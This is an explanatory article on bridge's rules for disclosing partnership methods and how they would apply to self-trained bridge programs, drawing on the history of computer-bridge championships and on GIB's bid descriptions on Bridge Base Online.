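# When the rules of a game require an AI system to explain its strategy

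## Which games require players to explain their strategy?

Most games let players keep their strategy to themselves, but contract bridge, a card game for two partnerships, requires players to explain theirs. Partners may inform each other about their hidden cards only through their calls in the auction and the cards they play, and their opponents have a right to know what those calls and plays mean. This duty to inform opponents, called disclosure, covers the partners' method but not the cards they hold.

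Human bridge partners can usually explain their bidding method as the rules require, because they discussed it or learned it from a book. A program that learned bridge by playing against copies of itself may bid well using a method that nobody, including its programmers, has written down. Before it can play under the ordinary rules, someone has to work out what its calls mean and explain them in a form that opponents can use at the table.

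### How bridge works

In bridge, four players sit around a table with partners facing each other, North and South against East and West. The dealer gives out the whole pack, so each player holds 13 cards and sees no others. The deal then has two parts, the auction and the play.

In the auction, players take turns making calls. A call can be a bid, a pass, a double of an opponent's bid (which raises the stakes) or a redouble. There are 38 different calls, 35 of which are bids. A bid names a number from one to seven and either a suit or "notrump". The bidder offers to win six tricks plus that number, with the named suit as trumps or with no trumps. For example, "one spade" is an offer to win seven of the 13 tricks with spades as trumps. Each new bid must outrank the one before it. Once someone has bid, three passes in a row end the auction, and the last bid becomes the contract.

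The declarer is the player on the side that won the auction who first named the contract's suit. The opponent to the declarer's left leads a card, the declarer's partner lays their hand face up, and the declarer plays both hands. Everyone must follow the suit led if they can. The highest card of that suit takes the trick unless somebody plays a trump.

The auction matters because ambitious contracts earn large bonuses. Taking ten tricks with spades as trumps scores 170 points for a pair that bid only three spades, and 420 for a pair that bid four (620 if the pair is "vulnerable", a status that raises bonuses and penalties). Partners use the auction mainly to work out how high to bid, since each sees only half of their side's cards.

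Serious bridge matches are usually between teams of four, with every deal played at two tables. One pair from each team sits North-South at one table, and the other pair sits East-West at the other. Each team therefore plays both sets of cards, which cancels most of the luck of the deal. The difference between the two results is converted to International Match Points, or IMPs. If one team scores 420 with the North-South cards and the other scores 170, the difference of 250 points is worth 6 IMPs. Larger differences earn fewer IMPs per point, so a difference of 4,000 points earns only 24.

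### What one bid tells the table

Suppose North opens the auction with one spade. North is offering a contract of seven tricks. In a common bidding system (the full set of meanings that two partners attach to their calls), North is also telling South that the hand has at least five spades and about 12 to 20 high-card points. An ace counts as 4 points, a king as 3, a queen as 2 and a jack as 1, which makes 40 in the pack. If South holds three spades and 13 points, South knows that the partnership has at least eight of the 13 spades and at least 25 of the 40 points. That is normally enough for ten tricks, so South can aim for four spades and its bonus.

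None of this can be inferred from the words "one spade" alone. Other pairs open the bid with only four spades, in which case South could count on only seven trumps. Similarly, an opening bid of one notrump shows a balanced hand of 15 to 17 points in some systems and 12 to 14 in others. An opponent with 16 points would benefit from knowing which range applies, because 16 points is probably the best hand at the table against the weaker range but probably not against the stronger one.

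In bridge, partners can agree on a convention, which is an artificial meaning for a bid. Many pairs, for example, use a reply of two diamonds to one notrump to show hearts. An opponent who took the bid literally would misjudge the bidder's hand, so the regulations of the Contract Bridge Association of Ireland, CBAI (2024), require the opener to say "Transfer to Hearts" aloud when their partner makes that reply. The announcement is only for the opponents, and the partner may not draw any information from it.

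The game still works when opponents know all this, because a call only narrows down which of about 635 billion possible 13-card hands a player might hold. Even after a full explanation of the one-spade opening, North could hold any of tens of billions of hands. The meaning of a call is therefore best thought of as a probability distribution over possible hands, given the auction so far and the call itself. Partner and opponents receive the same distribution, and each refines it using the 13 cards in their own hand.

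A player's duty to explain therefore depends on what their partner knows. The rules published by Danmarks Bridgeforbund, the Danish bridge federation, allow a player to depart from an announced agreement without telling the opponents, as long as the departure also surprises the player's partner. Opponents who draw a false conclusion from it have no claim to redress, because they had a right to know the agreed method and were told it.

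### Where the duty came from

Bridge inherited the problem from whist, which also had two partnerships and 13 hidden cards per player, but no auction. The dealer turned up the last card to fix the trump suit, and after that partners could inform each other only by their choice of cards. Around 1840 the better English players settled on a way to ask a partner to lead trumps, which was to throw away a high card and then a lower one of the same suit. An attentive partner would notice the odd order.

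William Pole, a leading authority on whist, attacked the signal in 1879. He argued that it was arbitrary and that partners arranged it beforehand. If they could agree that high-then-low means "lead trumps", he saw no reason why they could not also agree that a card thrown down sharply means one thing and a card laid down softly another. The Spectator replied in April of that year that the signal was usually fair, because all four players knew it and it was no different from asking for trumps out loud. The magazine objected only when two players who knew the signal played two who did not, because it then became a private "cypher", as objectionable as a kick under the table. The writer hoped that honorable players would always mention whether they answered the call for trumps.

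Pole thought it was wrong to arrange a code at all, whereas *The Spectator* thought the wrong was in keeping the code from opponents. The magazine's view eventually prevailed in bridge, but whist never made disclosure a law. In 1885 *The Spectator*'s *Developments of Whist* reported that nobody doubted the fairness of the signal any longer. It welcomed further conventions provided that they were "known or knowable to all". This was a weaker standard than disclosure, because it was thought to be enough that an opponent could buy a book explaining the conventions. The 1889 edition of Cavendish's standard manual, *The Laws and Principles of Whist Stated and Explained*, forbids any hint by word or gesture about the state of one's hand, but its laws and etiquette contain no duty to explain a convention.

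The auction made this arrangement much harder to tolerate. Sports Illustrated's *The Portland's Word Is Law* (1958) traces these games through the Portland Club in London, which made England's rules for each. Bridge arrived there in 1894, auction bridge followed in 1904, and contract bridge replaced it around 1929. Whist players had a handful of signals, but bridge players could attach private meanings to a large set of bids before anyone had played a card. Some wanted to go back to Pole's remedy. In The Spectator's *Destroying Bridge* (1927), a writer who claimed support at the Portland accepted one or two established conventions but wanted etiquette to bar partners from conferring before play.

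In March 1935, the Portland Club issued revised laws for contract bridge that required players to disclose their conventions. Shackle explained in *Bridge Notes*, a New Zealand newspaper column, that a player who used conventional bids without telling the opponents before play would now be as much a cheat as one who made secret signals. *Contract Bridge*, an Auckland Star report from the same month, describes a ban on any convention "the significance of which has not been announced". A local player quoted in the report approved but opposed abolishing conventions, since without them there would be no contract bridge.

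World of Playing Cards' *Cheating at Whist and Bridge* (2026) gives a later date, stating that partnerships did not have to reveal their conventions until bridge authorities made disclosure mandatory in the 1960s. The two reports from 1935 are hard to reconcile with this. Perhaps the principle was introduced in the 1930s, but tournaments did not routinely enforce it until a generation later. Today, under Law 40, which the Polish bridge union PZBS reproduces, a side harmed by its opponents' failure to disclose can obtain an adjusted score.

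### Games without such a duty

Chess and Go players don't have to explain their strategy to their opponents; they only have to make legal moves. Both players see the whole board, neither has a partner, and concealing a plan from the opponent is good play. In poker, some cards are hidden, but players still bet for themselves, and the rules forbid them to collude. A bet may carry information about the bettor's cards, but no player has a teammate who knows more than the others about what it means. Much of the skill is in interpreting opponents' bets and disguising one's own.

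In Hanabi, two to five players form a single team, and each holds their cards facing outward so that only the other players can see them. Players may give a limited number of hints about the color or number of a teammate's cards. Good teams give these hints extra meaning, much as bridge partners do with bids. This makes shared conventions very important, but there are no opponents to whom the team would have to explain them.

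| Game | Partners with hidden information to share | Opponents | Duty to explain methods to opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Go | No | Yes | None |
| Poker | No | Yes | None |
| Hanabi | Yes | No | None |
| Whist | Yes | Yes | Good manners at most |
| Contract bridge | Yes | Yes | Set down in law |

A duty to explain strategy makes sense only in games where partners send each other messages in front of opponents whom those messages can hurt. Even then, the rules need not impose it. Bridge is nearly alone among well-known games in giving opponents the right to know what the other side's messages mean. Other partnership card games, such as spades and euchre, have usual rules that do little beyond banning table talk. In baseball, which is less like bridge, the catcher uses secret signs to tell the pitcher what to throw, and the batting side isn't told what they mean.

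### Policies and self-play

A game-playing program chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a bridge auction, the situation consists mainly of the player's own 13 cards and the calls so far, and the policy assigns a probability to each of the 38 calls, with zero for illegal calls. For a hand with five spades and only 12 points, a policy might put 85 percent on one spade, 14 percent on pass and the rest on other calls.

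Programmers can write a policy by hand, as a long list of conditions. They can also use a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. The network takes in the cards and calls as numbers, combines them with its weights in successive layers of arithmetic, and outputs the probabilities.

In self-play, the program trains on its own games. Copies of the network take all four seats and bid a deal, at first more or less at random. The training software scores the result and adjusts the weights slightly, so that calls that led to good scores become more likely in similar situations and those that led to bad scores become less likely. It repeats this over millions of deals.

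This can produce conventions that nobody intended. Suppose that early in training the network happens to open one diamond a little more often on hands with long hearts. The copy playing as its partner will score slightly better if it responds as though hearts were likely. Once it does, opening one diamond with hearts scores even better, and each habit strengthens the other. After enough deals the pair has an artificial bid, although nothing in the process ever stated that "one diamond shows hearts". Training leaves a file of weights, which a bridge player couldn't interpret, and the network can generate any number of sample auctions, but somebody still has to work out an explanation from them.

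A policy also works in the wrong direction for this purpose, because it maps a hand to a call, while an opponent who has seen the call wants to know about the hand.

### Meaning, rule and reason

An opponent who says "explain your bid" after a one-spade opening could be asking for any of three things. The first is the meaning of the call, which is at least five spades and 12 to 20 points. The second is the rule that produced it, such as a procedure that counts points, then looks for a five-card suit, and picks the higher-ranking suit when there are two. The third is why the player thought the bid was best, perhaps because spades outrank the other suits and make it harder for the opponents to compete.

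Two pairs can attach the same meaning to a one-spade bid but use different rules to decide when to make it, or follow the same rule for different reasons. Meaning, rule and reason differ even more with a trained network. Its programmers have the complete rule, in the form of every weight, but opponents who were given the weights would learn nothing useful about spades from them. There may be no reason to report except that such bids scored well in training.

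Bridge requires players to explain what a call means, but they need not describe the thought process behind it or defend it as wise. This duty is much lighter than a general demand that an AI system account for its decisions. It is also easier to check, since anyone can compare the stated meaning of a bid with the hands on which the program makes it.

The meaning of a call can't be fully separated from the rule for the whole system. Under the Irish regulations, if a pair would have made some other call with certain hands, the opponents have a right to know that the call made excludes those hands. A complete explanation of one spade therefore depends on when the player would have chosen one heart, one notrump or a pass. Under the Danish text, partners who never discussed their method must still disclose whatever they have learned about each other's calls from experience. A pair of self-trained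 programs has only this kind of experience to disclose.

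## What must a bridge partnership disclose?

The duty to explain comes from the World Bridge Federation's *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2017* (2017), the current code for duplicate bridge, the tournament form of the game in which several tables play the same deals. Law 40 sets out what partners must disclose, and Law 20F governs questions and answers at the table. National and regional federations fill in the details with their own regulations.

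The verbs in the Laws indicate how serious a breach is. Failing to do what a player "should" do is an infraction, but directors (the officials who make rulings) seldom penalize it. They penalize breaches of "shall" rules more often than not, and "must" is the strongest word. When answering opponents' questions, a player "shall" disclose all special information that comes from partnership agreement or experience.

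### What counts as an understanding

Under Law 40, which the Polish union PZBS publishes in English, partners can reach an understanding explicitly, by discussing it, or implicitly, "through mutual experience or awareness". Suppose two partners agree that an opening bid of two hearts shows a weak hand with six hearts, but never discuss how good the hearts must be. Over a season together, South notices that North makes the bid even when the best heart is a nine. The pair must disclose this, even though they never agreed on it, because South now knows how poor North's hearts might be and the opponents don't.

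A player may make any call without announcing it beforehand, as long as it doesn't rest on an undisclosed understanding. The information a call carries must come from the current deal. A call must also have the same agreed meaning whichever partner makes it. North can't open one notrump with 12 to 14 points while South needs 15 to 17, even if both ranges are on the convention card. This restriction applies only to the partners' agreed methods, so one partner may still be bolder than the other in close decisions.

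Some methods belong to a stricter class called "special partnership understandings". A regulator can put a method in this class if many players in the tournament might not readily understand and anticipate it. Artificial calls belong to it automatically unless the regulator decides otherwise. A bid is artificial if it conveys something other than a willingness to play in the suit named, not counting what players generally take for granted. A pass is artificial if it promises more than a specified amount of strength.

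Law 40 gives regulators unlimited power to allow special understandings, ban them or attach conditions. Disclosure is required but not always enough, because a pair could explain an artificial bid perfectly and still not be allowed to use it.

### Cards, alerts and questions

Regulators also choose how pairs disclose their methods. They can require a convention card, which opponents may normally consult before the auction and at their own turns to call or play. The pair that wrote the card may not look at it during the auction, because the Laws generally forbid aids to memory, calculation or technique. Regulators can also require alerts, and failing to give a required alert promptly counts as misinformation, just as a wrong answer does.

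An opponent can ask for an explanation at their own turn during the auction, and again during the play. Law 20F gives them a right to know about the calls made, about "relevant alternative calls available that were not made", and about any inferences from the choice between them that the partners have an understanding about. Suppose South raises one spade to three spades and an opponent asks what the raise means. "Four spades and 10 to 12 points" may be true but incomplete. If South would have bid two notrump with four spades and a stronger hand, the opponent is entitled to know that too.

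North, the partner of the player who made the bid, gives the answer. North hasn't seen South's cards and can describe only the method, so the cards stay hidden. But South hears the answer too, which creates a problem. If North describes the raise as weak when South meant it as strong, South learns during the auction that North has misunderstood.

Law 16 makes such information unauthorized. South may not choose a call that North's answer suggests if there is a "logical alternative", meaning another call that a significant proportion of comparable players would seriously consider and some might choose. South also may not correct North's answer during the auction. If South's side wins the contract, South must call the director and correct the answer after the final pass. If South is defending, South must wait until the end of play to correct it, to avoid helping North. A player who realizes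 during the auction that their own answer was wrong must call the director and correct it before play begins.

The duty to answer has one important exemption, for inferences from "matters generally known to bridge players". Suppose North opens one spade, showing 12 to 20 points, both opponents pass throughout, and South holds only 6. South can infer that North probably has a strong hand, because the other three hands share 34 points and neither opponent has bid. South need not mention this to an opponent who asks about the opening bid, since any experienced player could work it out from the same facts.

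### An unusual opening bid

Suppose a human pair at a world championship wants to use the artificial bid from the previous section, an opening of one diamond that shows hearts. The regulations listed in the World Bridge Federation's *Conditions of Contest* include rules for registering systems, a Systems Policy, an Alerting Policy and guidelines on psychic bidding, a form of bluff.

A one-diamond opening that shows hearts and promises nothing about diamonds is artificial. That makes it a special partnership understanding by default, so the pair must first check that the Systems Policy permits it. They then register their system and list the bid on their card. When North opens one diamond, South alerts. If an opponent asks, South should say something like "at least four hearts, 12 to 20 points, and possibly no diamonds", and mention any hands that North would have opened differently.

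The Systems Policy has long had a class of "highly unusual methods", which the federation keeps out of many events. One example is an opening pass that shows the strength of a normal opening bid. Another is an opening bid at the one level that, by agreement, shows either length or shortage in a particular suit, or that shows length in one suit or another. A one-diamond opening that always shows hearts can avoid this class, but it would fall into the class if the pair also agreed to bid it on some hands with long clubs and no hearts. Even after a full explanation, opponents wouldn't know which suit the bidder held and would find it hard to prepare a defense.

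### When opponents are harmed

If an opponent discovers during the auction that an explanation was wrong, the director may let them change their last call, as long as their partner hasn't called since. Once it is too late to change the call, the director adjusts the score only if they find that the misinformation did harm. Players who misunderstood a correct explanation get no remedy.

To work out the harm, the director estimates what would have happened with correct information. The WBF Laws Committee's *Commentary on the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2019) describes a misinformed pair that stops in three notrump and fails by one trick, when it might have bid and made six diamonds. The director asks at least five players of similar standard what they would have bid. If half of them reach six diamonds, and making it depends on a pure guess about who holds a missing queen, the pair would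 have bid and made six diamonds about 25 percent of the time.

The director multiplies this by 1.2 to give the injured side the benefit of the doubt, which raises it to 30 percent. The other 70 percent covers six diamonds failing and the lower contracts. The allowance reflects how rough a poll of only five people is, since one change of mind moves the result by 20 percentage points.

In a team match, the adjusted result is a weighted average in IMPs. In another of the committee's examples, a team has a two-thirds chance of gaining 10 IMPs and a one-third chance of losing 6, so it receives 4⅔ IMPs.

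The injured side can still claim redress if it believed an implausible explanation. According to the WBF Laws Committee, playing in a way that fits the misinformation always counts as a consequence of it, even if the misinformation was hard to believe. The side forfeits redress only for harm it caused itself through an extremely serious error unrelated to the misinformation or through a failed gamble.

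When an explanation doesn't match the bidder's cards, either the explanation was wrong or the bidder forgot the system. Only a wrong explanation is an offense. Under Law 21, the director must presume that the explanation was wrong unless there is evidence to the contrary. To show that the bidder forgot, the pair therefore needs evidence of its system, such as a convention card.

### Departing from the announced method

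Players may also depart from their method on purpose. A psychic call is a deliberate and gross misstatement of a hand's high cards or suit lengths. North might open one spade with 4 points and two spades, hoping to keep the opponents from bidding a contract they could make. The call is legal if South has no more reason than the opponents to expect it.

The rule is fair because the bluff is dangerous for both sides. South, believing the bid, may raise to four spades and turn a small gain into a large loss. The danger is smaller if South has seen North do this before. Under Law 40, repeated departures from a pair's stated methods create an implicit understanding, which becomes part of those methods and which the pair must disclose. The Law does not specify how many departures this takes.

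South's own bidding can reveal the understanding. If South passes with a hand on which almost anyone would raise to four spades, the director may suspect that South knew not to trust North. If the director finds that undisclosed knowledge damaged the opponents, Law 40 requires an adjusted score and permits a further penalty. Regulators may also restrict artificial psychic calls, such as a bid that conventionally shows a very strong hand but is made with a weak one.

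### Two copies of one network

Laws 20F and 40 have no special provision for programs, so applying them to a pair of neural networks requires interpretation. Suppose North and South are identical copies of a network that learned by self-play, and they enter an ordinary tournament against people.

Identical weights probably amount to an understanding, even though the copies have never discussed anything and may never have sat at the same table before. Experience is enough under Law 40, and self-play looks very much like "mutual experience". Similarly, two strangers who had learned every bid from the same book couldn't refuse to explain their bids on the ground that they had only just met.

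The definition of misinformation supports this reading because it covers a failure to disclose a partnership's "method or understanding". Opponents would therefore have a claim even if shared weights were only a method. The natural conclusion is that the copies must disclose whatever either can infer from the other's calls, except what the general knowledge exemption covers.

Human partners know which of their bids are artificial because they chose them. The network's training never separated artificial bids from natural ones, so somebody would have to go through its calls and decide which ones the rules treat as artificial before the pair could alert correctly or ask a regulator for permission.

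The rule that a call must mean the same from either partner is easier to satisfy, since both copies use the same weights. The copies could still break it if the network receives "North" or "South" as an input. Training might then produce an opening of one diamond that shows hearts from North and diamonds from South. Designers can prevent this by describing seats only in relation to the dealer. They would also have to keep the copies from using a shared secret list of random numbers to change their code from deal to deal, because the list wouldn't come from the deal itself.

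#### Can a copy be surprised?

The rule on deviations is much harder to apply. Suppose the network opens one spade with a normal hand 97 times in 100, and bluffs with a weak hand and short spades the other three. Its convention card lists only the normal hand. The auction then continues in a way that is 20 times as likely after a bluff as after a normal opening, perhaps because both opponents are bidding strongly.

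A partner who knew how often the network bluffs would start with odds of 3 to 97 that the opening was a bluff. Multiplying by 20 gives 60 to 97, or a 38 percent chance. An opponent who relied on the card, and who thought that perhaps one opening in 1,000 is a bluff, would reach odds of 20 to 999, or about 2 percent. Law 40 doesn't allow the partner to have so much more reason for suspicion than the opponent.

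The copy in the partner's seat needn't calculate any of this, because training has rewarded it for replies that score well across all 100 openings, including the three bluffs. A practical test is whether its replies would be different if the bluffs never happened. If they would, the bluffs are already part of the method. This test is more practical than asking whether the copy has "reason" to be aware of the bluffs, since one could object that a network with only replies and no expectations can't have "reason" to be aware of anything.

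Randomizing the bluff wouldn't solve the problem. If North bluffs according to a random number that South can't see, South doesn't know whether North is bluffing on this deal. But South's replies still reflect how often North bluffs, which the opponents don't know. A copy can be as surprised as the opponents only if the opponents also know the frequency, so the pair would have to disclose it. The bluff would then be part of the announced method instead of a departure from it.

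Full disclosure could lead a regulator to ban a bid. An opening bid that usually shows long spades, but is sometimes made on a weak hand with short spades, begins to look like one that shows "either length or shortage" in a suit. The regulator might then treat it as a highly unusual method. Human players avoid this because they bluff too rarely and irregularly for an understanding to form, but that defence hardly applies to a self-trained network.

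#### What would the network leave out?

The exemption for general knowledge assumes that a player knows what other bridge players know. A network trained only by self-play has had no exposure to human auctions, so on a strict reading it can leave out only the rules and simple arithmetic.

It seems more sensible to judge an inference by its content than by where the player learned it. The network may have discovered for itself that a partner is probably strong when the opponents stay silent, but human opponents already know this, and explaining it would only waste their time. Disclosure matters most when general knowledge would mislead them. Most players assume that an opening bid of one notrump shows a balanced hand, with no suit of only one card. If the network often makes the bid with a single club, its partner will allow for that when replying, and the opponents need to be told. The network's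 designers would have to find such differences by comparing its habits with human ones.

#### Who answers the questions?

Law 20F assigns the answer to the bidder's partner, in this case the other copy. But the network can make calls but not describe them, so its designers would have to attach separate explanation software or give an operator notes. The Laws leave some room for this, since the director can instruct someone other than the partner to reply, and regulators may make rules for written explanations. Organizers of competitions between programs have written their own rules.

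A program could answer a question about a call by dealing thousands of random hands, running its network on each, and describing the hands on which it makes that call. A human player who did something similar at the table would be using an aid to calculation, which is banned "unless the Regulating Authority provides otherwise". A regulator could therefore permit the method for programs. Alternatively, the designers could do the work before the tournament and put the results on a card.

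In other respects, programs would be easier to regulate than people. Designers can leave partner's answers out of the network's inputs, whereas a human player has to try to ignore what those answers reveal. Even if the bidding copy received the answers, a correct one would give it no new information about the method, since the two copies can't have different versions of it.

Mistakes would also be easier to classify, because the network's system is whatever it bids, so it can't forget the system as a person can. If the explanation doesn't fit the hand, the explanation will usually be wrong or incomplete, which is also the presumption in Law 21. One mismatch wouldn't prove this, because an honest summary may leave out very rare hands. The director could settle the matter by running the network on many more hands and counting how often the bid differs from its description, which would give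 better evidence than any human pair could provide.

### The 2027 revision

The World Bridge Federation requires its Laws Committee to review the whole code at least once a decade, and the next edition is due in 2027. Its *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2027* (2022) invited suggestions from players, directors and federations worldwide. Contributors could propose changes to what a law does, or improvements to wording and layout that don't change its effect. The committee said it was inclined to concentrate on wording and layout. In the American federation's copy of *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2027*, Kelso, the committee's secretary, set a deadline of June 30, 2023, and asked people to resend any ideas they had submitted since 2017.

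The invitation doesn't mention computer programs. Someone may have proposed a rule for them anyway, but a review that concentrates on wording is unlikely to settle how a self-trained pair should explain itself. Small changes in wording could still matter. If the definition of an implicit understanding referred to discussion or agreement and no longer to experience, the argument that shared weights are an understanding would be weaker.

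In the meantime, the 2017 code remains in use with some amendments. The World Bridge Federation's *Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2023) announced revisions to Law 73, which covers communication, tempo and deception, and Law 89, which now covers prohibited behavior. The revisions took effect on January 1, 2024. The European Bridge League's *Supplemental Conditions of Contest* applied the 2017 Laws to its team championships in Riga in June and July 2026. Bridge Great Britain, which runs competitions between the British federations, still names the 2017 Laws in its regulations for matches in 2027.

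## How have bridge programs explained their bids in practice?

The American Contract Bridge League (ACBL) started an annual World Computer-Bridge Championship in 1997, and its organizers had to decide how one program should explain its bids to another. The World Bridge Federation later joined as a sponsor. Levy (2005), who organized the event from the start, wrote in *The 9th Annual World Computer-Bridge Championship* that its aim was to get developers to bring their programs to expert standard sooner.

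In the championship, two copies of a program play as partners, each on its own computer. A central program called the table manager deals the cards and passes calls and plays between the four machines. A program that communicates with its partner in any other way is disqualified. The partners resemble the pair of identical networks in the previous section, except that most of the programs, according to Levy, combined sets of rules with simulation. Their developers had therefore written much of the bidding system themselves and could describe it.

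### The rule on explainable bids

The ACBL's conditions (2002) already had a heading for "Explainable Bids", and its *World Computer-Bridge Championship, VIII* (2004) sets out the rule in full. The championship's history page (World Computer-Bridge Championship, 2018) still labels the conditions "as of 2004 and forward", so the 2004 text seems to have remained the basis for later events.

Each developer enters their program's methods in a shared spreadsheet, which marks explainable bids in red. A side that makes one of these bids has to describe it to both opponents. ACBL's *Allowable Systems and Conventions* makes few bids explainable, because opponents can load a program's convention card before the match. Natural bids of roughly the expected strength and shape need no explanation. Neither do transfers after a one notrump opening, although human players have to alert them. The red bids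 are less common ones, such as responding one notrump to one heart to show spades.

An explanation has to consist of statements from a fixed list, where *n* stands for a number:

| Subject | Permitted statements |
|---|---|
| Suit length | *n* cards in a suit, up to *n*, at least *n*, or a range |
| Strength | *n* total points, up to *n*, at least *n*, or a range; the same for points in one suit |
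| Aces and kings | The number of aces or kings, or the ace or king of a named suit |
| What the bid asks for | Aces, kings, a major suit (hearts or spades), a minor suit (clubs or diamonds), a four-card suit, support, or a lead in or outside a named suit |
| Whether the auction must continue | Forcing for one round, forcing until game, or promises a rebid |

The statements cover only the latest bid, interpreted in light of the auction so far, and may give only new information. The bidding side's program, its human operator or both can supply them.

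A bridge program explains its own bids, whereas human players explain their partner's. The ACBL could allow this because only the opponents receive the explanation. According to its conditions, the usual infractions involving unauthorized information don't happen in computer play.

The explanation of a bid can be sent electronically, or the opposing operator can type it in. Before a match, each operator declares whether they will enter the meanings of bids during the auction, after it, or not at all. An operator might choose not to enter them if their program already understands the opponents' conventions. Both sides check a record of the explanations that one side gave and the other entered.

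If an explanation turns out to be wrong, the director's first choice is to have the programs replay the deal with the correct information. Human players would remember the cards, so their director has to estimate what would have happened. The conditions are not intended to punish occasional, accidental misinformation. They are stricter about slow play, for which a program can lose up to 6 IMPs for each five-minute delay.

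### Putting a bid into the permitted statements

For example, an opening bid of two spades can show a weak hand with six spades and 5 to 10 points. The list can express this as "6 cards in spades" and "5 to 10 total points". If the program never makes the bid with four hearts, its developer can add "up to 3 cards in hearts", and if the program requires good spades, the developer can add "at least 5 points in spades". The championship treats this bid as natural, so an opponent would find it on the convention card and nobody would explain it during play.

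The translation loses very little, though "total points" could mean either high-card points in the whole hand or high-card points plus an allowance for long and short suits. High-card points and total points appear separately in the introduction to the list, but the list itself has no separate statement for high-card points.

Now suppose that an opening bid of two diamonds shows either a weak hand with six hearts and 5 to 10 points, or a strong balanced hand with 20 to 22 points and two to five cards in every suit. The list can describe each hand, but it has no "or" to join the descriptions. If the developer sends both, the opposing program will look for a hand with six hearts and no more than five, which cannot exist.

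The developer could instead choose ranges wide enough to include both hands: "2 to 6 cards in hearts" and "5 to 22 total points". This explanation would be true but almost useless, because about four in five possible hands fit these ranges, whereas only about one in 40 fits the actual agreement. An opponent would think a hand with three hearts and 12 points was likely, although the program would never open two diamonds with it.

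Adding "or" to the list would have been easy, but opposing developers would then have had to program a defense to a bid with two unrelated meanings. The ACBL generally excluded non-standard methods that required extensive programming by opponents. It based the permitted conventions on its General Convention Chart for human events, but also banned all artificial one-level opening bids. A one-level opening in a minor suit had to show at least three cards in that suit, and one in a major suit had to show at least four. The one-diamond opening that shows hearts would therefore be illegal in this championship, however well its developer explained it.

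The list also can't show that a bid usually, but not always, has a certain meaning. The network in the previous section that sometimes bluffs with one spade would have to either describe only its normal hand or give ranges wide enough to include the bluffs. Either choice would mislead an opponent about how likely a bluff is. A list of ranges suits bids that a developer defined by ranges, but a network that learned by self-play has no such definitions.

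### A month to prepare

By 2005, entrants had to submit their convention cards one month before the championship. Levy explained that developers needed the time to enter detailed information about their opponents' methods and to program defenses. Since the programs already had this information when play began, they needed few explanations at the table. When they did need one, an operator typed it in.

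The 2005 final showed how much the meaning of an opponent's bid can matter. WBridge5, by the French developer Yves Costel, played Jack, a Dutch program that had won the previous four championships. On one deal, each program, sitting East, bid three clubs after its partner had opened one diamond and North had doubled. Jack's bid showed diamonds as well as clubs, while WBridge5's showed 8 to 10 high-card points and wasn't forcing.

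After Jack's bid, WBridge5 competed to five hearts and made the doubled contract, for 650 points. At the other table, Jack let WBridge5 play five clubs doubled, which also made, for 550. WBridge5 gained 15 IMPs. Levy suggested that Jack was less likely to bid five hearts because it lacked the information that its opponents had good fits in two suits. The auctions differed in other ways, so the meaning of three clubs may not explain the whole difference.

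A program can also rely too heavily on a description. *19th World Computer-Bridge Championship*, a report on the 2015 event, describes a deal on which Micro Bridge was declarer after an opponent had opened three clubs, a weak bid with a long suit. Micro Bridge assumed that the opener had at most 11 high-card points. Once the play had revealed nine points in that hand, the program ruled out a missing king, worth three points, and played for the other opponent to hold it. The opener had the king. The report defends the assumption because it helps on 98 percent of the deals where someone makes such a bid. A human declarer might have treated 11 as a guide and allowed for 12.

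### After the official championship

The official World Computer-Bridge Championship no longer exists. Its website lists the 23rd event, held in San Francisco in December 2019, as the last. According to the ACBL, Micro Bridge beat Synrey Bridge, a Chinese program, by 120 IMPs to 35 in the last final. The other entrants were WBridge5, Q-Plus Bridge, RoboBridge, TCS BridgeBot and Meadowlark Bridge.

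An unofficial championship began in 2022. WBridge5 won that year, and Q-Plus Bridge won the next. The organizer's page, *More About the Bots*, describes mostly programs from the official event, including Jack, which won it ten times. The organizer rewrote two of the bidding systems for one of these programs, Bridge Captain, with occasional help from its retired author. Such rewriting is practical only when a program keeps its system in a form people can edit. The page mentions neural networks only in connection with Costel, who became involved in research that used WBridge5 as a test opponent.

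A program that bids with a neural network can still play at such a table. Lorand Dali released one called Ben (Bridge ENgine) as open source in 2022. It connects to a table manager through the Blue Chip Bridge protocol, the message format that the championship adopted for deals, calls, plays and explanations. The format comes from the British company Blue Chip Bridge, where Ian Trackman developed a table manager.

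Early versions of Ben could neither alert nor explain their bids. *Bridge Engine*, the project page that Dali maintains under the username lorserker, no longer lists those features as missing. It does still list understanding other players' explanations, so even perfect disclosure by opponents would not help Ben. Under the 2004 conditions, Ben's operator would have had to choose "not at all" when asked about entering the meanings of bids.

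### GIB's descriptions on Bridge Base Online

Far more people encounter bridge programs online than in championships. Bridge Base Online (BBO), a website where people play with and against robots, has used Matt Ginsberg's program GIB since July 2005. GIB won the computer championship twice. According to BBO's *What is Bridge Bingo?*, players in BBO's robot tournaments can click on any bid to see its meaning, and can hover over a bid they are considering to see how their GIB partner will interpret it.

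The descriptions come from GIB's database of bidding rules. Dali put the number of rules at over 10,000 in *Ben on BBO*, a forum thread that began in 2024. Developers can correct a wrong description in such a database, but players have found many kinds of error. In the 2018 thread *Faulty Explanations of Bids*, jm02130 complained about misleading descriptions, and other players added examples. One player had seen one heart raise described as 11 to 13 points and another as 15 or more, with no documented way to raise with exactly 14. The same player had often seen "4+ diamonds" on bids that the robots always made with at least five.

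Even a correct description can mislead if the notation is too terse. In *Are Gib Bid Descriptions Accurate?*, Mike (2021) expected a robot partner to have 11 high-card points, but it had only two. The description had a minus sign after the number, which meant "11 or fewer".

GIB may also depart from its own rules. For years BBO ran a basic version that always made the bid in its database, and an advanced version that sometimes simulated other bids to see whether they would score better. In *Understand GIB bid explanations* (2014), a player reported that a robot had raised their suit with no cards in it, a bid that was supposed to show at least two. The reply was that robots sometimes deviate because of simulations, and that the explanation describes the agreement, not the cards held. The same principle applies under the Laws, as long as the departures haven't become a habit.

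By 2018, one player had seen advanced GIB make bids on hands that differed from the bids' descriptions by up to four points and two cards in a suit, sometimes both at once. The player had also repeatedly seen it raise one notrump to two notrump, an invitation to bid game, with 8 points when the description gave 9. They wanted BBO either to cap the deviations or to change the description to "8 or 9".

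Another player answered that changing the description might be logically impossible. GIB invites with 8 points because its partner will assume 9. If the description became "8 or 9", the partner would accept the invitation less often. Inviting with 8 might then no longer be worthwhile, so GIB would stop doing so and the new description would also be wrong. The same player agreed that if basic GIB often invited with 8, the description was incorrect, since the basic version didn't simulate.

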